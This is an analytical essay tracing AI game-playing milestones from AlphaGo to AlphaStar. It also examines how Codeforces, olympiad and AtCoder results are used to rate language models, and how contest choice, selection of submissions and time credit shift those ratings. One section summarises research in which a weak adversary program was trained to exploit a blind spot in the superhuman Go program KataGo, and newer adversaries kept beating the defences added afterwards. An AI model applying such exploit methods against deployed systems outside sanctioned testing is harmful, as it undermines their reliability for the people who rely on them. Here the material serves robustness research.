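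AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 behind closed doors in October 2015. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game, in which it answered Lee's brilliant 78th move with a mistake. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called the result a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted".

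By the Elo formula, a score of 4 out of 5 corresponds to a rating lead of about 240 points. Five games give as rough an estimate as Deep Blue's six, but AlphaGo's next matches removed the doubt about its strength. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with two main neural networks and a search procedure. A neural network is a large formula with millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are useful.

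The *policy network* takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from expert human games until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This form of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. Even without search, the network could beat strong existing Go programs.

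The *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games whose winners were known. It served the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function, which was largely hand-written.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, used both networks to explore possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

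Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is its probability from the policy network, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.40 and 60 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.30 and 15 tries, so it scores about 0.64. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far, because B is promising and less explored. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 scores only 0.01, so the search skips it. The policy network narrowed 200 legal moves to a few by giving most of them very low probabilities.

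When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of who would win, one from the value network and one from quickly playing the game to the end with a simpler move-picker. It then updated *Q* for every move on the path. When its search time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo therefore needed to evaluate several thousand times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue. Fotland had been right about brute force, and a network could learn from examples the pattern recognition that Go players call intuition.

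### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo began by imitating human players. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and the rules. It used one network for both policy and value, and dropped the quick playouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, using search to choose each move. It recorded how often the search had tried each option and who eventually won, and DeepMind repeatedly trained its network to predict both. Since the search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, each round gave the network a slightly stronger player to imitate. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that after three days and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's specialised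 chips, while the earlier version had used 48.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. Within hours of training, AlphaZero was beating Stockfish, a leading chess program. A 2016 post in Communications of the ACM had said it was unclear whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to board games where Monte Carlo search worked less well. Chess was such a game, and AlphaZero's results settled the question 21 months after the post.

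AlphaZero's learning procedure worked across a class of games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

### What people said the wins meant

Before the Seoul match, DeepMind's Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that because the methods were general-purpose, they might one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". He also told reporters, according to MIT Technology Review, that the techniques would contribute to his team's work on general AI. After the match, Google published a more guarded assessment in which DeepMind called the result promising for other problems but said a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still "a long way" off.

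In Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017), DeepMind named new medical cures, lower energy use and new materials as possible targets. When AlphaGo Zero appeared that October, Hassabis singled out protein folding and said the technology was ready to make progress on real problems. A DeepMind spokesperson made a narrower claim, telling Vice that the approach might extend to structured problems "that share similar properties to a game like Go", such as planning.

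In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson over whether one small team could make an AI that rapidly outgrew everyone else's, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many firms sharing many specialised components. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo fitted his side, since one company with one big insight had overtaken all its rivals without buying or borrowing their refinements. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he added that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but thought progress in narrow systems should have looked slower and more piecemeal if Hanson was right.

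Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need so many tools, combined in such complicated ways, that no single one would give its owner a decisive lead. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and asked for a dataset of software innovations rather than one striking example. That request was sensible, but given his argument, hardly any single system could have changed his mind.

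Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked in May 2017 what made Go convenient for a machine. His list had seven items:

- The rules involve no chance.
- Both players see everything.
- The available moves are separate and countable.
- A perfect simulator exists, because the game is its own simulator.
- Games are short, at about 200 moves.
- The winner is clear, and a program can find out quickly, over and over.
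- Large collections of human games are available to learn from.

Karpathy compared this with a robot picking items off warehouse shelves, which must deal with a physical world that no simulator copies exactly. He concluded that AlphaGo was a narrow system, though parts of it could be useful elsewhere. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) made much the same case, placing Go in the simplest category of AI problems.

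One item on Karpathy's list was out of date after five months, because AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. The others have held up as a guide to where AlphaGo's methods would work. Such a list is more useful than a bare dismissal because it identifies what would make a test harder. The next contests lacked some of the conveniences he listed.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's base. In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army. Both games hide much of the map and require thousands of decisions in real time, whereas Go players see the whole board and play shorter games. Like Go, both games have an exact simulator and a clear winner.

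| | OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Placing | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019 | Above 99.8% of ranked human players in October 2019 |
| Restrictions on play | 17 of 117 playable characters; no items that let a player control extra units | A camera view like a person's; at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds |
| Training | Ten months; about 45,000 years of play | 971,000 human games, then 44 days of play among its own versions |

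OpenAI's restrictions helped the machine by making the game smaller, although the human champions accepted the same rules. DeepMind's restrictions hindered AlphaStar by making it play more like a person. DeepMind introduced them in response to an earlier version, which had beaten two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018 while seeing the whole visible map at once. One of those professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, then won a live game against a version that had to move a camera.

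OpenAI also let the public play against its system for several days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. AlphaStar earned its placing in anonymous games on the official European server, where it reached the top league with each of the game's three factions. These games were a stronger test than a short exhibition, but they did not show that AlphaStar could beat the world's best player.

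In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that complex video games begin to capture the messiness of the real world, and that it hoped systems able to master them would be highly general and useful outside games. In January 2019 DeepMind said that AlphaStar's way of handling long sequences could be useful for weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding.

OpenAI offered some direct evidence that its Dota learning algorithm could transfer to a physical task when it used the same training code to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. In October 2019 a later version manipulated a Rubik's Cube, but it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. OpenAI closed its robotics team by 2021, partly because robots supplied too little training data. Success at Dota did not guarantee that the algorithm would work reliably on a physical task, or that a company could give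 a robot enough practice.

### What came of the claims

DeepMind's methods transferred to problems where a computer could check the answer. Starting in 2022, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that worked out the effects of its moves without being given the rules, helped compress YouTube videos. In the same year, AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication as a game in which fewer steps meant a better score. For one kind of arithmetic, it found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. AlphaProof later applied AlphaZero's approach to formal mathematics.

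These results support the spokesperson's claim about structured problems. Each task had a rule that scored attempts automatically, and a computer could make as many attempts as its owners would pay for. Most of the results also came after the five-year window for a claim about a named field.

Hassabis's forecast that DeepMind would make progress on protein folding came true on time, but AlphaFold 2 worked differently from DeepMind's Go programs. In 2020 the program predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier ones, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presents AlphaFold as a consequence of AlphaGo. Both systems used deep neural networks, but AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, with no opponent and no tree search. AlphaGo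 Zero's ability to learn without human data was therefore weak evidence for the forecast. Successes in image recognition, where networks also learned from large sets of known answers, were more relevant.

Weather forecasting is a similar case. DeepMind's successful weather models learned from decades of past observations, with no self-play.

General-purpose ability came from language models rather than game-playing systems. In February 2019, two months before the Dota match, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text. Its larger successors could translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, although nobody had trained a separate system for each task. DeepMind, OpenAI, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Karpathy had all discussed what game-playing systems implied for AI, but none of the interpretations from 2016 and 2017 described above pointed to text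 prediction.

Language models succeeded by absorbing as much human knowledge as their developers could collect, which was the opposite of the lesson many people took from AlphaGo Zero. Quanta Magazine (2018) had described a trend among researchers towards doing without such knowledge. Ideas also moved from language research to games. AlphaStar's network included a transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced for translation.

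The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore has a mixed result. Hanson expected breadth to require a complicated assembly of tools, but one fairly simple design, trained on a great deal of text, produced a wide range of abilities. His estimate of centuries already looks far too long. Yudkowsky was closer on both points, and he had named AI's ability to absorb human knowledge quickly as something to watch. His view that one team would leap ahead of the rest looks less accurate, since several companies have built models of similar strength. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also judge that general AI progress has not come in very large jumps, and base DeepMind's safety planning on that assumption. AlphaGo's sudden rise was a poor guide to general progress because Go is one task, and progress on one task can be abrupt while average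 progress across many tasks is smooth.

### Reinforcement learning comes back

Reinforcement learning later returned as a way to train language models. In 2022 OpenAI used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained OpenAI Five, to train models to follow instructions, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. From 2024 developers used reinforcement learning much more heavily to teach models to reason through problems. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely.

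DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that this kind of training raised its R1-Zero model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Like AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero saw no human demonstrations during this training, but it started from a network that had already learned from trillions of words of text.

The same report suggests that not all of AlphaGo's methods carried over to text. DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but could not make it work well at scale. Text can branch in vastly more ways than Go, which offers a few hundred moves at each turn, and they found it hard to train a value network to evaluate a half-finished argument.

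Search also changed how AlphaGo Zero learned, because it gave the network a better move to imitate at every turn. Without such a search, basic reinforcement learning for a language model often gives one reward at the end. The 2026 interview *Eric Jang*, about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, explains that this makes it hard to tell which of more than 100,000 pieces of text made the difference.

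Modern reasoning models are trained more like the first AlphaGo than like AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo imitated human experts and then improved through trial and error, and reasoning models do the same on a much larger scale. Hassabis, who has an interest in AlphaGo's legacy, wrote in 2026 that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

The 2016 claims deserve partial credit. Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo's techniques would contribute to general AI, and within the ten-year window reinforcement learning had become an important part of training general-purpose models. The sentence in The New York Times was also loosely correct, since much more general AI did follow a win at Go within a decade. But those models got their breadth from text. Someone who had used the 2016 result to decide what to build next would have kept building self-play systems for richer games,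 as both companies did until 2019, and would have missed the main route to general AI, which was training on text.

AlphaGo's win also gave almost no evidence about whether reinforcement learning would help outside games. Go had every convenient property on Karpathy's list, so the method was likely to succeed there whether or not it would work elsewhere. Better evidence came only when developers tried the method on language models.

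### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

During the Lee match, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a human could spot AlphaGo's mistakes. He argued that its strange moves were probably strong moves that people did not understand. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the program might be "superhuman with bugs", and that people might remain able to exploit stronger machines for longer than he had thought.

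In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a study of KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any person. They trained a second program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, and the adversary could use a copy of it to predict its replies.

The adversary's best method was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surround the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so more search alone did not remove the error.

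The adversary was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat easily. The results therefore form a circle in which KataGo beats the best human players, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The adversary also beat two other leading programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them, so they shared the weakness to some degree. But it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of those games, far less than against the program it had trained on.

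The weakness proved difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. Newly trained adversaries won 91% of games against KataGo after its developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. They won 81% against a program that the researchers had trained, over repeated rounds, on its losses to new adversaries, and 78% against one that the researchers had built on a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the old attack, but the new adversaries won mostly with new versions of the ring.

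Go should be a good setting for building a reliable system, because the rules are exact, the program can practise without limit, and every training game has an opponent trying to win. DeepMind anticipated part of the problem with AlphaStar, whose training included programs built to find the main agents' weaknesses. KataGo's ordinary self-play rarely produced the ring, so training did little to teach the program how to handle it. Games against human champions rarely produced it either, so the weakness went unnoticed through years of superhuman results.

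## Codeforces ratings of language models

A high placing in a programming contest seemed more likely than a win at Go to matter outside the contest, because companies pay for code. The usual yardstick is Codeforces, which rates contestants and problems on the same scale.

Contestants typically get five to ten problems and about three hours. One problem, Backspace, has a rating of 1500. The program receives two strings of letters and must decide whether someone typing the first could produce the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so trying every combination of backspaces would be far too slow, but a program that compares the strings from the last letter backwards finishes almost at once. Codeforces runs each submission on hidden tests, and one wrong or slow answer means no points for the problem.

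### From AlphaCode to o3

DeepMind's AlphaCode solved the problem Backspace in 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a language model trained on public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. In ten simulated contests, it finished on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, slightly below the median.

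Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238, higher than 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suspected that this percentile differed from the one within contests because strong competitors enter more often and so make up more of the field in any one contest. They also noted that both groups had chosen to compete, so neither represents programmers in general. They called contest problems "a meaningful benchmark for many aspects of intelligence", which is too vague to score.

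A year later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile, in a long table of exam results. OpenAI summarized the table as "human-level performance on the majority of these professional and academic exams" and drew no conclusion from the Codeforces rating.

GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 was a false negative because it greatly understated how useful the model was to programmers. They were already using it to write and fix ordinary code, and OpenAI's older Codex model had powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

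Other results in the same report were better evidence of how useful GPT-4 would be at work. It wrote correct code for 67% of the short Python tasks in the HumanEval test. On LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Much routine programming is closer to the easy problems, so a rating near the bottom of Codeforces was likely whether or not the model was useful at work, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

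AlphaCode's rating was 846 points higher than GPT-4's, but AlphaCode was a specialised system that DeepMind never released as a programming assistant. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, appeared in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile, still by generating up to a million candidate solutions and choosing ten with hand-built rules.

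In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a general-purpose model, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI called o1's rating of 1673 "a new milestone for AI performance in competitive programming". In December 2024 it announced a rating of 2727 for its next model, o3.

| System | Year | Rating | Percentile the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | 72nd |
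| GPT-4 | 2023 | 392 | below 5th |
| AlphaCode 2 | 2023 | not given | 85th |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 | 2024 | 2727 | 99.8th |

OpenAI's paper, published two months after the announcement, gave an early version of o3 a rating of 2724. It concluded that more training and computing had made the company's models "nearly match the best humans in the world". According to a more cautious passage in an appendix, o3 would by OpenAI's estimate rank among the top 200 active users, but the very best people "remain much stronger than o3" and solve more than 85% of the problems in the contests they enter.

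OpenAI also made a signal claim, that it expected these models to lead to "many new use cases" in science, programming, mathematics and elsewhere. The claim has no date, and a handful of new uses would satisfy it, so it was not a risky forecast. It came true in mathematics well within the five-year window.

### How to rate a model that never entered

Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live contests, so developers simulate past contests and find the rating that fits the model's rank, as Quan and colleagues did in CodeElo. The developers' choices at each step can change the rating.

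Codeforces sorts its contests into four divisions, with Division 1 the hardest. OpenAI tested o3 on 12 contests that were open to Division 1 users and took place after the model's training data ended, which limits contamination. Quan and colleagues used 54 contests and left out the hardest division. The choice of contests affects the rating. In their test, o1-mini's rating was 1906 in Division 3 contests and 1197 in contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2.

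OpenAI allowed o3 ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed every hidden test. Human contestants can also resubmit, but during a contest they see results only from preliminary tests, so they may stop at a program that later fails. OpenAI argued that this difference mattered little, because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually thorough and o3 rarely needed many attempts.

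The method of choosing the ten submissions made more difference. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 solutions, and a learned scoring function ranked them. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten solutions picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet the top-ranked solution passed. The rating of 2724 therefore measures o3 together with its ranking method and a lot of computing. OpenAI had measured the effect of this kind of selection on a version of o1 with extra programming training. Discarding solutions that failed the public examples raised its rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

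Codeforces awards fewer points for later solutions and deducts points for failed attempts. A model can work on all the problems at once and finish in minutes. Quan and colleagues gave models full credit for speed, while OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

OpenAI had not explained this when it announced the 2727 rating, and some Codeforces users were doubtful. One of them, raoxj (2024), calculated in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* what a model would need to solve if it always answered correctly within a minute. In one recent Division 1 contest, it could reach a performance rating of 2727 by solving the two easiest problems and having an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated only 2100. Its speed on these easier problems would raise its performance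 rating above their difficulty ratings.

The doubt was reasonable, but OpenAI's paper later answered most of it. The paper withheld the speed bonus and listed every problem. o3 had solved eleven problems rated 2700 or higher, including three of the more than 20 rated above 3000. Selection also mattered, since only 3% to 12% of o3's solutions to those three problems were correct.

A model's percentile depends on which humans it is compared with, and the developers' percentiles are not comparable with one another. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it at the 72nd percentile in 2022, while o1-preview's slightly higher 1258 put it at the 62nd in 2024. OpenAI reported a rating of 808 for GPT-4o, which it placed at the 11th percentile, and 392 for GPT-4, which it placed below the 5th. In November 2024, Quan and colleagues compiled percentiles from the public ratings of Codeforces users. In their table,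 808 is at about the 31st percentile and 392 is at the 11th. Small differences in rating matter more at the bottom, where 90 points separate the 1st percentile from the 14th.

### One model, several ratings

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported a Codeforces rating of 2029. A later DeepSeek report gave a rating of 1530 for the same version. In Quan and colleagues' table, 2029 is at the 98th percentile and 1530 is at the 87th.

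In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite this gap as a reason to study what changes a rating when the model stays the same. They collected 260 problems from 37 Codeforces contests held from February to September 2025, and used language models to write most of the 13,691 tests for checking solutions. The five models they rated were DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each experiment used eight contests, two from each division.

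| What they varied | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|
| Submitting the correct solution first, or only after all the failures | 394 points, in one contest |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points |
| Repeating the run, averaged over eight contests | 349 points |
| Repeating the run, in one contest | 1,348 points |

These are the maximum effects, and typical ones were smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the order of submissions changed the rating by an average of 17 points when the model had three solutions to submit and 70 points when it had nine. The effect was larger with nine because more submissions could fail before the correct one.

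Contest division had a large but inconsistent effect on ratings. Kimi K2 was rated about 2390 in Division 1 and 1500 in Division 4, whereas most of the weaker models that Quan and colleagues had tested did best in the easiest contests. Their explanation was that a model tends to get its highest rating in contests that match its level. If so, a developer could raise a model's rating without changing the model, by choosing suitable contests.

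The gap of 1,348 points arose because DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run of a Division 1 contest and none in another. When a model can solve so few of the problems, solving one more or one fewer moves it ahead of or behind a large part of the field.

Averaging over more contests removes much of this noise. Quan and colleagues found that a model's rating usually varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. If the contests are independent, the uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of their number:

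400 / √54 ≈ 54 points for 54 contests

400 / √12 ≈ 115 points for 12 contests

If o3's rating varied as much as those of the models that Quan and colleagues tested, the choice of contests alone would make its published rating uncertain by more than 100 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons are "unreliable and potentially misleading" unless developers standardise and report their settings. That is right for models 100 or 200 points apart, but too strong for the rise from o1 to o3, which was more than 1,000 points under one developer's method. However, the early o3 had help from a ranking method that o1 may not have had.

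### The problems nobody's model could solve

In June 2025 a different group, which included medallists from international programming contests, challenged reports that language models had overtaken elite programmers. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests, capturing each on release, before any solutions were online. They gave each model one attempt per problem and no tools.

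They also computed ratings differently, by comparing the model's successes and failures with the ratings of the problems rather than placing the model in a contest. They then used the Elo formula and a prior guess about the model's rating to find the most probable rating given those results. This calculation doesn't include speed. They estimated that full credit for speed raises a model's rating by 200 to 300 points.

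OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first among the 20 models, with a rating of 2116, which is in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83.1% of easy problems (rated up to 2000) and 53.5% of medium ones (up to 3000). None of the models solved any of the hard problems (above 3000).

People could cite the 2116 as proof that models rival the best programmers, or the zero as proof that they cannot reason. The two figures agree. For a solver rated 2116, the chance of solving a problem rated 3000 is

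1 / (1 + 10^((3000 − 2116) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^2.21) ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6%, or about one problem in 163. This solver would have a 54% chance of solving none of 100 such problems, and a higher chance if the problems were harder. A person with the same rating would probably also have scored zero.

The formula fits less well on the easy and medium problems. It gives a solver rated 2116 a 97% chance of solving a problem rated 1500 and a 10% chance of solving one rated 2500. Unless the problems in each tier were rated unusually close to 2000, o4-mini-high missed more easy problems and solved more medium ones than a typical person with its rating would.

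In the paper's other results, human contestants performed fairly consistently across types of problem, while the models did not. The o4-mini-high model rated above grandmaster level (2400) in combinatorics and in dynamic programming, which builds an answer from smaller cases. Its rating was about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with the judge. Most models rated below 1500 on problems that depend on spotting one key fact. The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code.

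Zheng, Cheng and colleagues concluded that high performance came largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning". Their error analysis gives this some support, but the score of zero on hard problems doesn't, because that score is what we would expect from the rating alone.

Their evidence on tools is indirect. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. Without tools, the medium-effort version rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, and the group attributed most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points to tools. A terminal lets a model compile its program, run the examples, and compare its answers with those of a slow but reliable solution. But the two figures came from different evaluations, perhaps at different levels of effort, so tools may account for less than the whole gap. Human contestants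 also run their programs before submitting them, so models tested without a terminal lack a tool that people have.

The group also found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900 in the newest contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 1400. These drops are another reason to treat a rating as temporary. The group suggested that problem-setters had begun to choose tasks that are hard for current models, to limit cheating. An ordinary change in contest style could also explain the drops.

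*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published the same month, drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same models. It tested them on past problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, and from the world finals of its university counterpart, the ICPC. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high reached medal level, and the paper said their abilities "rival those of top human competitors". Much of the disagreement comes from using medals as the measure, because a contestant can win one without solving the hardest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's IOI results were five bronzes and one silver. Solutions to past finals are also online, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training.

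*LiveCodeBench Pro* predicted gold-level results "in the near future", and OpenAI reported them at both contests by September 2025. The gap the paper described was real for the models it tested, but was a poor guide to how long it would last.

### Olympiad fields and optimisation contests

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than the models of that spring. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 403 problems from 72 informatics olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, counting the best of eight solutions from each model. GPT-5 came first. It would have won gold in half the contests and a medal in 89%, and it beat 82% of contestants on average.

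Zou and colleagues also estimated GPT-5's Codeforces rating at 2414 by matching contestants to their Codeforces accounts. That is well above the 99th percentile in Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users. The same answers therefore placed GPT-5 in the top 1% of Codeforces users but only the top fifth of olympiad contestants. Olympiad contestants have usually come through national selection, while anyone can open a Codeforces account.

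Models with similar medal counts can also differ in overall performance. The high-effort version of GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, won gold as often as GPT-5 but beat only 73% of contestants on average, so it must have done much worse in the contests where it missed gold.

Zou and colleagues rated DeepSeek-R1 at 1617, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* had rated it at 1442. Including DeepSeek's own two figures, the model has four published ratings, which span almost 600 points.

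The setters of Codeforces and olympiad problems already know the solutions. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 contests from the Japanese site AtCoder in which nobody knows the best possible answer. A typical task is to plan a short delivery route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. Contestants improve their programs for about four hours in short contests and one or two weeks in long ones.

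Imajuku and colleagues let o4-mini-high revise its solutions for four hours per contest. Its rating on AtCoder's scale was 2104, in the top 11.8% of regular contestants, but its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%. The ranks differ because a few excellent results raise an AtCoder rating a great deal while poor results lower it only a little, which is meant to encourage people to take risks. The model reached a performance of 1600 in 32.5% of contests. People with ratings close to its own did so in 56.2%, and people rated between 1600 and 1700 in 33.9%. The researchers recommend using average performance to compare AI with people.

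AtCoder's rating can also understate a model's ability, because it stays low until a contestant has entered enough contests. On a subset of ten problems, o4-mini-high's average performance fell by only 109 points, but its rating fell from 2104 to 1386. On that subset, it ranked lower by rating than by average performance.

The model's average performance was higher in short contests (1677) than in long ones (1307). It wrote more than 100 programs per problem, which no person could do in four hours, and this gave it an advantage when the human contestants had time to explore only a few approaches. In contests that lasted a week or two, people found more sophisticated solutions that the model did not match. The model had only four hours in both kinds of contest, so the comparison does not show how it would have performed with the full two weeks a human contestant could have.

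A model's standing can depend on the task, even within one olympiad. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks from different years. They worded each task in nine ways and ran each wording nine times, for 81 solutions per task.

| Task | GPT-5.5, average score | All contestants, average score |
|---|---|---|
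| Prisoner Challenge, 2022 | 67 | about 38 |
| Message, 2024 | 31 | about 38 |
| Migrations, 2025 | 25 | about 38 |

The average contestant's score varied by less than two points between the tasks, while GPT-5.5's varied by 42. The model would have seemed far above the average contestant if tested only on Prisoner Challenge, and well below if tested only on Migrations.

GPT-5.5 scored highest on the oldest task, whose solutions had been online the longest, and all three tasks predate the end of its training data. Contamination may explain this pattern, but three tasks are too few to separate it from ordinary differences between problems. The scores also don't measure the best GPT-5.5 could do, because it worked at medium effort and submitted once without feedback, while the students could submit up to 50 times per task and see their results.

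The prompt's wording also affected scores. On Prisoner Challenge, the model's average ranged from 58, when the prompt explained the task as if to a beginner, to 79, when it told the model it was competing against other solvers. Gold medallists averaged 77, so the prompt alone determined whether the model's average was above or below theirs.

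## Live programming finals and the software work that followed

Most Codeforces ratings of language models came from replayed contests, so developers could choose the contests, the number of attempts and how to account for time. From July 2025, companies also ran their systems during live finals, on problems that only the setters had seen. A live final rules out contamination and fixes most of the contest conditions in advance, but a company can still withhold a bad result.

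### The finals of 2025 and 2026

| Final | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd of 13 | 1st |
| IOI, 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 of 600 points | 591.23 |
| ICPC, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 |
| ICPC, September 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd |
| AtCoder algorithm, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 of 8,300 points | 4,300 |
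| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia | 535.40 of 600 points | 498.27 |

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year. In the heuristic division, they all work on one open-ended optimisation problem. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours and could resubmit as often as every five minutes. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a model that ran without human help. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model started strongly, briefly fell behind after leading, and lost at the last minute to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho.

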